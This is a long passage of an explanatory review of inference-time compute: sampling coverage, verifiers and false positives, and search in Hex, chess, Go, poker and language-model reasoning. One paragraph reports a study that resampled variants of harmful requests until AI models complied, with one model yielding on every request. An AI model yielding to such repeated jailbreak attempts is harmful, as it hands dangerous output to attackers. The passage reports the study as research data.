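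Comparing the two Llama models gives a rough conversion into training compute. Meta trained both on about 15 trillion tokens, so the larger model took about nine times as much compute to train, and it uses about nine times as much inference compute per answer. On MiniF2F, GSM8K and MATH, the smaller model had higher coverage at every inference budget that Brown and colleagues compared. On these benchmarks, it therefore saves nearly an order of magnitude of training compute without needing extra inference compute. On CodeContests, the larger model almost always had higher coverage. Of the three benchmarks that favour the smaller model, only MiniF2F lets a program recognise a correct answer, so the advantage in coverage carries over to accuracy only there.

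When coverage was plotted against the logarithm of the number of tries, the curves for models from one family had nearly the same shape and slope, but some lay further to the right. To match a larger model's coverage, a smaller model therefore needs to multiply the number of tries by about the same factor whether coverage is low or high. A common scale for training and inference requires this kind of regularity, which seems to exist for coverage, at least within a family.

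The SWE-bench result is less favourable to sampling than it looks. An issue counts as solved if any of the 250 attempts passes the benchmark's own grading tests, which a programmer fixing a new bug would not have. The system that scored 43 per cent had to submit one answer, so comparing its score with sampling's 56 per cent means comparing accuracy with coverage. The tests also gave inconsistent results for the same code on 11.3 per cent of the issues, though leaving those issues out changed little. On CodeContests, the tests can instead understate coverage, because for 35 of 122 problems they reject at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct.

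Coverage can also include lucky guesses. On AIME, a maths competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing would reach 50 per cent coverage after about 700 tries per problem. To check whether guessing mattered in their data, Brown and colleagues read 105 correct answers that the 8-billion-parameter model gave to GSM8K problems, and found that over 90 per cent were reached by correct reasoning. Only 15 came from problems that the model gets right at most a tenth of the time, where guessing would matter most. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found correct answers with faulty reasoning at every number of samples, and found them more often on harder benchmarks.

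### Why the average follows a power law

Brown and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of coverage often falls as a power of the number of tries, much as loss falls with training compute. When coverage is high, this quantity is close to the share of problems still unsolved. The power law is surprising because, if each try solves a given problem with probability p, the chance that it remains unsolved after k tries is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially and so much faster.

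*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) resolved the puzzle. The average mixes problems with very different values of p. The easy ones are solved within a few tries, so after many tries almost all the unsolved problems have a tiny p. How fast the average improves depends on how many of those there are.

Suppose the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Averaging (1 − p)^k over that range gives 1/(k + 1), so the unsolved share is 10 per cent after 9 tries and 1 per cent after 99. This average falls as a power law with exponent 1, even though the chance of failure on each individual problem falls exponentially. More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1), the negative logarithm of coverage falls as k^(−b). Under mild assumptions the converse also holds, so a power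 law in the average implies such a tail of very hard problems. When b is smaller, more of the problems are very hard and coverage rises more slowly with additional tries.

On MATH, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 82.9 per cent after 100 tries and 98.44 per cent after 10,000. The unsolved share fell by a factor of 11 with 100 times the compute, so b is roughly 0.5, and halving the number of unsolved problems takes about four times as many tries. The estimate is rough because only two of the 128 problems remained unsolved after 10,000 tries.

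The theory also explains an exception to the power law. In an earlier study, researchers sent AI models many variants of harmful requests until one got through. The results followed a power law for most models, but the success rate rose faster for Llama 3 8B. Schaeffer and colleagues found that every request got through to this model within the permitted number of tries, so the tail of very hard cases was missing.

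If p is exactly zero for some problems, coverage never reaches 100 per cent and a power law will eventually overestimate it. Iyengar treated each of 175 systems that various teams had submitted to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues, as one attempt. Of these issues, 26 were solved by none of the systems and 67 by fewer than 5 per cent of them. A power law fitted to a few of the systems overestimated the coverage of the whole pool every time, by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

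### Majority vote

When no test or proof checker is available, the simplest way to choose is to submit the most common answer. Accuracy improves with more samples at first, then levels off. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 20 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 25 per cent of the time. With five samples, the right answer may be the most common by chance, but with a thousand, the wrong one almost always is. As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of problems on which the right answer is the model's most common one, even if coverage keeps rising.

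For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, that share is a little over 40 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for a single answer. Brown and colleagues tested three methods: voting, picking the answer scored highest by a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and voting weighted by the reward model's scores. All three levelled off at around 100 samples. From 100 to 10,000 samples, the last two of the four orders of magnitude of inference compute, coverage rose by more than 15 points, but the best method improved only from 40.50 to 41.41 per cent.

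Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, which rules out essays and most code. It does badly when there are many plausible wrong answers. *FineVerify* (2026) tested voting on BrowseComp-Plus, where a model has to find facts through long searches, and accuracy hardly changed between 1 and 16 samples.

### Trained verifiers and the 30-fold model

A verifier can do better than a vote because it can recognise a correct answer that appears only once. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced the GSM8K dataset to test verifiers, using GPT-3 models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model on about 7,500 training problems, had it write 100 solutions to each, and labelled every solution by whether its final answer was right. They then trained a second model to predict the label. On test problems,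 the first model again wrote 100 solutions, and the system submitted the one the second model rated most likely to be right. When both models had 6 billion parameters, this system slightly outperformed a single answer from the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Cobbe and colleagues likened the gain to a 30-fold increase in model size.

OpenAI trained both models on about 300 billion tokens, so their training compute differs in proportion to their size rather than its square. The larger model took 3.2 × 10²³ operations and the smaller one 1.1 × 10²², a ratio of 29, or 1.5 orders of magnitude. This ratio somewhat overstates the gain, because the larger model was trained on so little text for its size. By the corrected loss formula from *Chinchilla Scaling*, two compute-optimal models with the same losses would differ in training compute by a factor of about 19. The gain is therefore about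 1.3 to 1.5 orders of magnitude.

For each question, the small model writes 100 solutions and the verifier reads them all, so together they process about 200 times as many tokens as one answer contains. Each token takes 29 times fewer operations than in the large model, so the total is about seven times the compute of the large model's single answer. The exchange rate is log 7 / log 29, or a little under 0.6. Training the verifier adds little to this, because with solutions of at most 400 tokens it takes well under 1 per cent of the compute used to pre-train the small model. The rate is much more favourable than the rates of 1 to 2 that Ord took from earlier work, but it holds for one kind of problem, with a verifier trained on thousands of examples of that kind. With a small training set, verification didn't help.

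Accuracy rose as the number of solutions per problem increased to about 400 and then fell, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution with a very high score. Taking a vote among the highest-scoring solutions helps a little. The best number to include was 3 to 5 out of 100 solutions, and about 30 out of 3,200. Iyengar shows that when a system submits the highest-scoring answer, its accuracy approaches the share of correct answers among those with the very highest scores as samples accumulate. More samples therefore help little if the verifier is good on average but wrong at the top of its range.

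Results on GSM8K also show how reference curves can mislead. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from the scores of their fine-tuned models that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters, 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80 per cent of the problems in one try. Two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) reached 81.5 per cent with a model of 1.3 billion parameters and a verifier. Measured against the 2021 curve, that would be a gain of nearly seven orders of magnitude in model size, but most of it came from training rather than inference. Fine-tuning on practice problems written by GPT-3.5 raised the small model's score from 44.6 to 68.2 per cent, and the verifier added the last 13 points. A curve measured with one way of training can't show how much training compute a technique replaces in a model trained another way. It is also debatable how much of GPT-3.5's training compute should be counted as part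 of the small model's.

### False positives and the span

Unit tests, small checks that programmers write for their code, are the usual verifier for programs. They reject most wrong programs, but not all. A wrong answer that a verifier accepts is a false positive, and drawing more samples does not make false positives rarer.

Iyengar gives an exact formula for a system that submits an accepted answer at random. Let t be the probability that the verifier accepts a correct answer and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Each try then produces an accepted correct answer with probability tp, and an accepted answer of either kind with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). After N tries the chance of submitting a correct answer is

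(tp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are correct. The second is the chance that the verifier has accepted at least one answer, which approaches 1 as N grows. The first factor doesn't depend on N, so it is the ceiling on their product. The odds of a correct answer at this ceiling are the model's own odds of being right, p/(1 − p), multiplied by t/f. A verifier that accepts correct answers at 20 times the rate it accepts wrong ones can therefore improve the odds at most 20-fold.

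For the problem with p = 0.01 from the start of this section, and a verifier that accepts every correct answer, the formula gives:

| Wrong answers accepted | Highest possible accuracy | Tries needed to get nine-tenths of the way there |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 230 |
| 0.1% | 91% | 209 |
| 1% | 50% | 115 |
| 5% | 17% | 38 |

A better verifier raises the ceiling and makes more samples worthwhile, so the span of repeated sampling depends on the verifier as much as on the model. Rejecting correct answers does less harm than accepting wrong ones, because it amounts to a lower p, which more samples can make up for. It still hurts when there are few samples. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found that adding a model-based verifier to a single attempt lowered the success rate from 32.5 to 25.1 per cent, because the verifier rejected working fixes and there was no second attempt.

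Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling for real models. They sampled at least 200 programs for each task in HumanEval and 50 for each task in MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They used the original tests as the verifier, and much more thorough versions, which other researchers had written later, to check whether a program was really correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those by weaker models were wrong more often. For many of the weaker models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single try. Such a model can't match GPT-4o by resampling against these tests, even with unlimited compute.

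Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many tries are best if submitting faulty code does damage. When a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even with free compute. Easy tasks yield a correct program within a few tries, so later tries go to hard tasks, where a program that passes the tests is more likely to be a false positive. When errors did less harm, the best number varied a lot between models. It was much higher for Code Llama than for Llama 3.1 70B, and they found no obvious reason for the difference.

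The argument is mathematically correct, so the dispute is about how low the ceiling is in practice. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, and better tests would raise the ceiling. Proof checkers don't have this problem. GPT-4o also solves most HumanEval tasks on the first try, so a weaker model has to be nearly perfect to match it. The target would be lower on a harder benchmark. However, Stroebl and colleagues point out that everyday programming rarely comes with human-written tests, and model-written tests may be worse.

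Iyengar confirmed part of Stroebl and colleagues' result and qualified another part. Across 17 models on HumanEval, the chance that a wrong program passes the original tests rises with the model's ability, from 1.5 per cent for Vicuna-7B to 31 per cent for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found a fall with ability, but in a different fraction, the share of passing programs that are wrong. Both can be true. Suppose a weak model writes correct programs 10 per cent of the time and has Vicuna's rate of 1.5 per cent. About 12 per cent of its passing programs are wrong. For a strong model that is right 90 per cent of the time and has GPT-4o's rate, only about 3 per cent are. The strong model's wrong programs are more likely to pass, but it writes so few of them that its passing programs are more reliable.

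When verifiers gave a score, a stronger model's wrong answers passed more often because the passing score wasn't calibrated to each model. At a fixed passing score, 16 of 19 reward models passed wrong answers from Llama 3.1 70B more often than those from the 8-billion-parameter version. When Iyengar set a separate passing score for each Llama model, so that 90 per cent of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 passed the larger model's wrong answers more often, which is what chance would produce. Pass-or-fail tests don't allow this adjustment because they give no score.

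### Models that check answers

Since 2024, developers have increasingly used language models themselves as verifiers. Asking one judge several times, or asking several judges, helps only if their mistakes are independent. For MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, Iyengar used the verdicts of eight language models on answers by Llama 3.1 70B. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight models. Taking a majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1 to 95.5 per cent and that of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 per cent, and barely changed final accuracy. On GPQA's difficult science questions, the judges' disagreements were more useful, and nine verdicts added 4.8 points of accuracy with 64 samples.

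Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, gave models pairs of their own answers, one correct and one wrong, and measured how often a model scored the wrong one at least as high. They split the probability of this mistake, q, into variance, q(1 − q), and squared bias, q². Repeating the judgement and averaging the scores removes variance by making the ranking more consistent, but if the model tends to rank a pair wrongly, it will then do so every time. In experiments with Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B on maths, code and puzzles, variance kept falling with more compute while bias levelled off. They estimate that bias would eventually make up 91 to 99 per cent of the remaining errors.

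They also devised a cheaper procedure, in which the model repeatedly sorts its answers into random groups of four and scores each group together. In most of their tests, this procedure matched or beat the best accuracy of the strongest earlier method and cost 17 to 42 per cent less. With 128 answers to choose from, its accuracy still levelled off 14.3 points below coverage on average.

Even the strongest current models often fail at tasks they can do. On Terminal-Bench 4, where a model carries out tasks on a computer by typing commands, Buvanesh and colleagues report that going from one try to five raises the coverage of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 13.0 points and that of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by 20.9. A good enough verifier would recover much of that difference for at most five times the compute of a single try, plus the compute used for checking.

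Some tasks allow better checking than others. *FineVerify* breaks a search question into sub-questions and has the model check each candidate answer against the evidence for each one. On BrowseComp-Plus, its accuracy rose from 49.5 per cent with one sample to 70.0 per cent with 16, and was still improving. It had passed GPT-5 by 12 samples. The result can't be converted into an exchange rate without knowing both models' training compute, but it shows that gains from checking extend further than those from voting on the same task.

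Checking answers also uses compute, but many comparisons count only the samples. A verifier that reads an answer and returns a score uses about as much compute as writing the answer did, so each sample takes two units of compute instead of one. If the verifier instead reads the answer and writes a critique of the same length, and does so five times, each sample takes 11 units, and the same budget covers less than a fifth as many samples as it would with scoring. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) compared the two kinds of verifier, including the compute for checking, and found that those that only return a score are more efficient at realistic budgets.

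A developer who expects many questions of the same kind can do the checking once, in training. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) had Qwen3 models write up to eight solutions per problem, check each one five times and then train on those that passed. In most settings, the trained model answering once outperformed the original model using the same sampling and checking on every new question, which can take 48 calls per answer.

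## Search in board games

A program that searches in a board game uses what it has found so far to decide which moves to examine next, whereas repeated sampling starts every attempt from scratch. The rules determine which position follows from each move and who has won at the end, which makes this search easier than searching through written reasoning. Researchers can also measure the strength of programs by having them play each other. Some of the cleanest measurements of the trade-off between training and inference compute come from games, as do some of the largest figures.

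### How the search works

A chess or Go program can't examine every line of play, so it has to choose which ones to examine. Monte Carlo tree search does this by building a tree. The root is the current position, the branches are moves, and the other nodes are the positions those moves lead to. In AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, a neural network guides the search. The network takes a position and returns a value, which estimates how well the player to move is doing, and a prior probability for each move (Neumann and Gros, 2024, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*).

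The program starts at the root and chooses a branch. At each position it takes the move with the highest score on

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average value the search has found for the move so far, P is the network's prior probability for it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of tries for all moves from that position, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network likes but the search has rarely tried. Suppose the program has tried move A 40 times with an average value of 0.55, and move B 9 times with an average of 0.50, and the priors are 0.5 and 0.3. With c = 1, A scores 0.55 + 0.085 and B scores 0.50 + 0.21, so the program follows B even though A looks better so far.

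The program continues in this way until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree, then adds it. The network evaluates the new position, unless the game is over, in which case the program uses the actual result. Older versions played random moves to the end of the game instead of using a network. The program then passes the value back along the path and updates the average of every move it took, switching sides at each step because a good position for one player is bad for the other. If the new position is worth 0.30 to the player choosing between A and B, the average for B drops from 0.50 to 0.48.

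After a fixed number of rounds, the program plays the move it has tried most often. Each round adds one node and takes about one network evaluation, so inference compute grows in proportion to the number of nodes. With a single node, the program plays the move that the network prefers, without any search.

AlphaZero also searches during training. It plays games against itself, searching before every move, and adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and the winner of the game. Much of the bare network's strength therefore comes from earlier search, and search also accounts for most of the training compute in such a system.

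### Ten times the training for fifteen times the search

The Elo scale rates players from their game results. A player with a lead of d points has winning odds of 10^(d/400) to 1, which is about 2 to 1 for a 120-point lead and 10 to 1 for a 400-point lead.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models to play Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Board sizes ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The networks were tiny, and the smallest had a single layer of one neuron. On the largest board, a network with two layers of 512 neurons (about 500,000 parameters) was enough for perfect play, which Jones checked against MoHex, an established Hex program.

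On every board, the best rating for a given amount of training compute stayed flat at first, then rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, then levelled off at perfect play. Jones's fit for the rising part is

Elo = 510 × log C − 430 × b − 4,400

where C is training compute in operations, b is the length of the board's side, and zero is the rating of a perfect player. A tenfold increase in training compute therefore adds about 500 points, and each step up in board size multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven. On the 9 × 9 board, the climb from random to perfect play takes about 3.6 orders of magnitude and ends at around 10¹⁶ operations. Chinchilla's training took tens of millions of times as much.

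The slope means that a player with twice the compute wins roughly two games in three. Jones compares this to a simple game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute and the highest number wins. There, a player with twice as many draws wins two-thirds of the time. Hex players might likewise be drawing from a pool of strategies that grows with compute, though Jones says the match may be a coincidence.

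All of these models used 64 nodes per move, in training and in play. Jones then took finished models and varied only the search in play, from 1 node to 512. Combining these results gave a formula for the inference compute T needed to reach a given rating:

log T = 29 − 1.2 × log C + 0.004 × Elo

The coefficient of 1.2 means that ten times more training compute cuts the search compute needed by a factor of about 15, until the search is down to a single node. The formula counts operations rather than nodes, so it already accounts for larger networks using more compute per node.

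Cutting training compute by two orders of magnitude requires 2.4 orders of magnitude more search to keep the same level of play. By the formula, a model trained with 10¹⁶ operations needs about 630,000 operations of search to play 1,000 points below perfection, while a model trained with 10¹⁴ needs about 160 million. These absolute numbers are rough because Jones rounded the constants, but the ratio of about 250 depends only on the 1.2 in the formula. For a network of fixed size, that ratio means searching 500 nodes instead of 2, which is nearly the whole range Jones tested. Going from 1 node to 512 increases inference compute by 2.7 orders of magnitude and replaces about 2.3 orders of magnitude of training compute.

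According to the formula, ten times the search adds 250 points if training is fixed, and ten times the training adds 300 if inference compute is fixed. The earlier figure of 500 is higher because the best model for a larger training budget usually has a larger network, which uses more inference compute for the same 64 nodes.

Each model's rating follows an S-shaped curve as search increases, so added search replaces less training compute towards both ends of the curve. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted one of Jones's curves with a more flexible formula, which accurately predicted results at search sizes left out of the fit.

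Jones was surprised by the trade-off, having expected the same benefit to take much less inference compute than training compute. Jones's explanation is that search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up.

These results warrant caution because Jones altered AlphaZero substantially to make small networks run fast, and Hex has very simple rules. Elo ratings also assume that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by a predictable margin, an assumption that often fails. When Jones instead rated every model by its games against one strong opponent, the slope rose from 510 to 600 points per order of magnitude. Jones's data are still the usual source for estimates of how much training compute search can replace in games, and Epoch AI used them in its own estimates.

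### Chess with and without search

People measured the value of search in chess long before programs used trained networks. In the early 1980s, Ken Thompson had the chess program Belle play against itself at different search depths. Belle searching three moves deep scored 4 out of 20 against Belle searching four deep, which in turn scored 5.5 out of 20 against Belle searching five deep. Thompson estimated that searching one move deeper added about 250 rating points, or about 100 points for each doubling of speed. This is roughly 330 points for ten times the compute, somewhat more than in Hex.

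*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) gives modern ratings for the same networks with and without search. The researchers ran a tournament with 400 games between each pair of players. The players included AlphaZero, its open-source successor Leela Chess Zero, and Stockfish, the strongest conventional engine, as well as transformers the researchers had trained to play without search.

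| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | 2,025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | 2,299 | 95.4% |
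| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 s per position | 2,935 | 100.0% |

With 400 simulations, or rounds of search, AlphaZero gains 693 Elo points over its policy alone and Leela gains 566. Since 400 is 2.6 orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in simulations adds about 270 points for AlphaZero and 220 for Leela, close to the 250 that Jones's formula gives for Hex. The agreement may be partly luck, since the games and networks are so different, but it suggests that Jones's figure isn't specific to small boards.

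A program's strength also depends on how it distributes its search. One of the two versions of Stockfish spends 50 milliseconds on every legal move, even the hopeless ones, which adds up to about 1.5 seconds in a position with roughly 30 legal moves. The other takes about the same total time but can drop bad moves early and concentrate on the rest, and it is 224 points stronger.

Ruoss and colleagues tested whether a network could learn from a chess engine's search during training and then play without searching. They had the engine Stockfish evaluate every legal move in every position from 10 million human games, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning after a particular move. They trained a transformer to predict these estimates, and it plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. The largest version reached a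 rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but 2,299 against other programs there.

At 50 milliseconds each, those labels took Stockfish about 8,864 days to produce, or 24 years on a single processor. Even at 100 billion operations a second, that comes to about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations. Training the largest transformer took about 5 × 10²¹ by the 6ND formula, more than sixty times as much. Most of the compute used to move search into training therefore went into fitting the network to the labels.

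Playing without search can also take nearly as much compute as playing with it. The 270-million-parameter model processes 79 tokens for each legal move, so one turn takes about 1.3 × 10¹² operations if it reprocesses the position for each move. AlphaZero's network is a tenth of the size, but it applies most of its parameters at each of the 64 squares, so its 400 simulations take about 1.4 × 10¹² operations. Processing the position once and reusing the result could cut the transformer's total to less than a tenth. Ruoss and colleagues did not try to make their models fast and describe them as impractical for tournaments with compute limits.

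The transformer is 412 points weaker than the Stockfish setting that labelled its data. Increasing the model from 9 million to 270 million parameters added 274 points, or about 185 for each tenfold increase. At that rate, the model would need around 46 billion parameters to match that Stockfish setting. But the last doubling, from 136 million, added only 40 points, and Ruoss and colleagues aren't sure that scale alone would close the gap. They also think a model trained this way is unlikely to surpass its teacher by much. AlphaZero's training doesn't have that limit, because each improvement in the network makes the next round of search stronger.

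Better training methods can replace search too. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother et al., 2024) kept the same data and model sizes but spread each label over neighbouring values, which closed the puzzle-solving gap between the transformer and AlphaZero with 400 simulations. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, 2024) designed transformers specifically for chess. Ruoss and colleagues report that these beat the general-purpose transformers of similar size while using fewer operations. The amount of training compute that search replaces therefore depends on the training method, as it does on GSM8K.

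The best chess engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela as of April 2026. These come from a computer rating list and aren't comparable with Lichess ratings.

### Other scaling studies

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and Pentago, two games in which players try to get several pieces in a row. Elo ratings again rose with the logarithm of training compute, and also with network size. Neumann and Gros point out that this is a power law in the odds of winning, because Elo is a logarithmic measure of those odds. At Jones's 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, the odds grow as compute to the power 1.25.

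Neumann and Gros also worked out the best network size for a given training budget. The networks that DeepMind used in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are far smaller than this. If the result applies to Go and chess, networks up to a hundred times larger would have reached higher ratings with the same training compute. That is uncertain, because Go and chess are much bigger games and DeepMind used a different kind of network. Small networks also have an advantage during play, because a program with limited time per move can search more positions if each one takes less compute to evaluate.

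*Parameters, data, search, and latency in a small chess evaluator* (Alsakka, 2026) reports a more recent chess experiment that varied parameters, training data and search one at a time in a network with 3.45 million parameters. The main result concerns how much search adds when the network stays the same. The much larger figures for Go and poker are based on the same comparison.

### AlphaGo Zero

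AlphaGo Zero was the version of DeepMind's Go program that learned entirely from games against itself. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports a rating of 5,185 for the full program with search, far above any human, and 3,055 for its network alone, well below the best professionals.

The difference of 2,130 points corresponds to odds of about 200,000 to 1, which is too lopsided to measure by having the two play each other, so the estimate depends on chains of results through players of intermediate strength. Search still clearly helped AlphaGo Zero enormously.

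Noam Brown, who built poker programs at Carnegie Mellon University and now works at OpenAI, has estimated that AlphaGo Zero would need roughly 100,000 times as much training to play as well without search. Its ratings with and without search were measured, but the factor of 100,000 is an extrapolation. AlphaGo Zero's network had tens of millions of parameters, so one 100,000 times larger would have trillions, and nobody has trained a Go network of that size. To convert the rating difference into training compute, one has to assume how many points each tenfold increase in compute would add across the whole range.

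| Points per tenfold increase in training | Training compute needed to add 2,130 points |
|---|---|
| 600 | 3,500 times |
| 500 | 18,000 times |
| 400 | 210,000 times |
| 300 | 13 million times |

Jones found the first two slopes in Hex, using two ways of rating the players. The slope is 400 if a player with twice the compute wins exactly two-thirds of the time. Jones's formula gives 300 if inference compute must stay fixed. A factor of 100,000 is well within this range, but so are factors ten times smaller and a hundred times larger, and none of these slopes comes from Go.

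The choice of baseline is also debatable. DeepMind designed the network to work with search, and on Neumann and Gros's curve it was much too small for its training budget. A developer who wanted to play without search would have used the same compute to train a larger network, which would have scored more than 3,055 points. Search would be worth less if measured against that network.

### Poker

In poker, players can't see each other's cards, which makes search much harder. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) illustrates the problem with a coin toss. The first player sees how the coin landed and either sells it or plays on. If the first player plays on, the second player guesses how it landed. Selling earns 50 cents if the coin is heads and loses 50 cents if it is tails. The second player should then guess heads 25 per cent of the time.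 If the payoffs for selling are swapped, the second player should guess heads 75 per cent of the time, although nothing has changed in the part of the game where the guess takes place. So a poker program, unlike a chess program, can't analyse the current position without considering what might have happened earlier.

Before 2017, poker programs usually worked out a strategy for the whole game in advance. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so they solved a simplified version and applied the answer to the real game. Brown and Sandholm call the result a blueprint. Their method then solves a more detailed version of the rest of the hand during play, while ensuring that the opponent can't gain by having steered the game towards that situation.

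The simplified version of poker groups similar hands into buckets and treats all hands in a bucket identically. On the podcast No Priors, Noam Brown compared the number of buckets to the number of parameters in a neural network. His team's programs grew from 5,000 buckets to 30,000 and then 90,000. In 2015 the team challenged four leading professionals over 80,000 hands and lost. The program trained for months on around a thousand processors or more, but it made each decision in about 10 milliseconds, while the professionals sometimes thought for minutes.

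Noam Brown later analysed what search would have added. In a TED talk of October 2024 (transcript on VoiceTube), he said that 20 seconds of thinking gave the same improvement as scaling up the model and its training 100,000 times. The podcast gives the same figure. The comparison is ambiguous. At one point he describes a model 100,000 times larger that also trains for 100,000 times longer, which would take ten billion times the training compute if compute per step grew in proportion to model size. He then restates it as a single factor of 100,000 for model and training together, which is how others usually quote it. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* (2025), the hosts give a factor of only 1,000 to 10,000.

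The chart on scaling in poker in Noam Brown's lecture slides, *RL for LLMs* (2026), shows that the number comes from a medium-sized game in the 2017 paper rather than full no-limit hold'em. The paper measures exploitability, which is how much worse a strategy does against the best possible opponent than an optimal strategy would. Calculating it requires finding the best reply to the entire strategy, which is practical only in smaller games.

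Brown and Sandholm measured how much search reduced exploitability for blueprints they could build, so the comparison to a model 100,000 times larger must be an extrapolation. By Noam Brown's account, three years of work had scaled the programs up by a factor of about 100, which leaves another factor of about 1,000. For the later programs in full hold'em, the factor of 100,000 can't be literal, because the last betting round has only about 2.5 billion different hands and 100,000 times 90,000 buckets would be 9 billion. Before the programs reached that size, every hand would have its own bucket and adding more would do nothing.

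The matches against professionals support the importance of search but don't measure how much it contributed. In 2017 the team's new program, Libratus, beat four leading players by a wide margin over 120,000 hands. But the team had completely redesigned the program after the first match, so search wasn't the only difference. A later program for six players, which looked only a few moves ahead and needed less than $150 of cloud computing to train, also beat professionals. Noam Brown takes this as evidence that the main advance was the algorithm, since anyone who knew the method could have achieved the same result twenty years earlier.

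### Why a rate of 1.2 and a factor of 100,000 are compatible

Jones measured how much extra search replaces each tenfold increase in training compute, while Noam Brown's figure is the total over many such increases. At Jones's rate, replacing five orders of magnitude of training compute takes a millionfold increase in search over the network alone. Jones tested no more than 512 nodes. A gain of that size would also be impossible on a 9 × 9 Hex board, where going from random to perfect play takes less than four orders of magnitude of training compute. Full-sized Go and no-limit poker are much more complex, so programs can keep improving for much longer.

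In the poker example, going from 10 milliseconds to 20 seconds multiplies the time per decision by 2,000, or 3.3 orders of magnitude. If the program used the same hardware for both, 3.3 orders of inference compute replaced five of training, or roughly 0.7 orders of inference per order of training. If it instead used one processor for the quick decision and a thousand for the search, inference compute rose by 6.3 orders and the rate was roughly 1.3. The true rate could therefore be close to Jones's. Noam Brown also sees no conflict between the two results. In the same talk, he mentions a 2021 paper which found that ten times the thinking was worth about ten times the model size and training, evidently a rounded version of Jones's result.

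Starting from no search also gives the largest possible total. A program that already examines 10,000 positions per move has used four of the six orders of magnitude, and at Jones's rate the remaining two would replace less than two orders of magnitude of training compute. Most published chess and Go programs are in this situation because their developers always intended them to search.

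## Tree search with language models

When a program searches through written reasoning, a position is the question plus the steps so far, and a move is usually one reasoning step, such as a line or paragraph of a solution. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) defines this setup formally. The program makes a move by appending the new text, which determines the next position exactly. But no rule stops it from appending a false step, so it can't rely on fixed rules the way a board-game program can.

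There are also too many possible next steps to list, so the program samples a few from the language model and ignores the rest. A chess search corrects its network's mistakes whenever it reaches a checkmate, but a finished text solution doesn't show whether its answer is right, so the program still has to rely on its scorer.

### Scoring steps and keeping the best

Ideally, a partial solution would score 1 if some continuation leads to a correct solution and 0 if none does. A process reward model is a language model trained further to estimate roughly this score after every step. People can label the steps in its training data, but that is expensive. The usual alternative is to take questions with known answers, cut a solution off after a step, and have a language model finish it, say, 16 times. The step's label is the share of those attempts that reach the correct answer, so if 4 of the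 16 do, the label is 0.25. These labels measure how likely that model is to succeed from there, so a sound step towards a difficult argument can score lower than a careless step that the model usually recovers from.

Beam search is the simplest way to use the scores. With a budget of 16 and a width of 4, the program samples 16 first steps, keeps the 4 with the highest scores and samples 4 continuations of each, for 16 again. It repeats this until the solutions are complete, then chooses among the final answers. Beam search wastes less compute than repeated sampling on solutions that began badly, but it can't return to a good beginning once it has dropped it.

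### When search beats sampling

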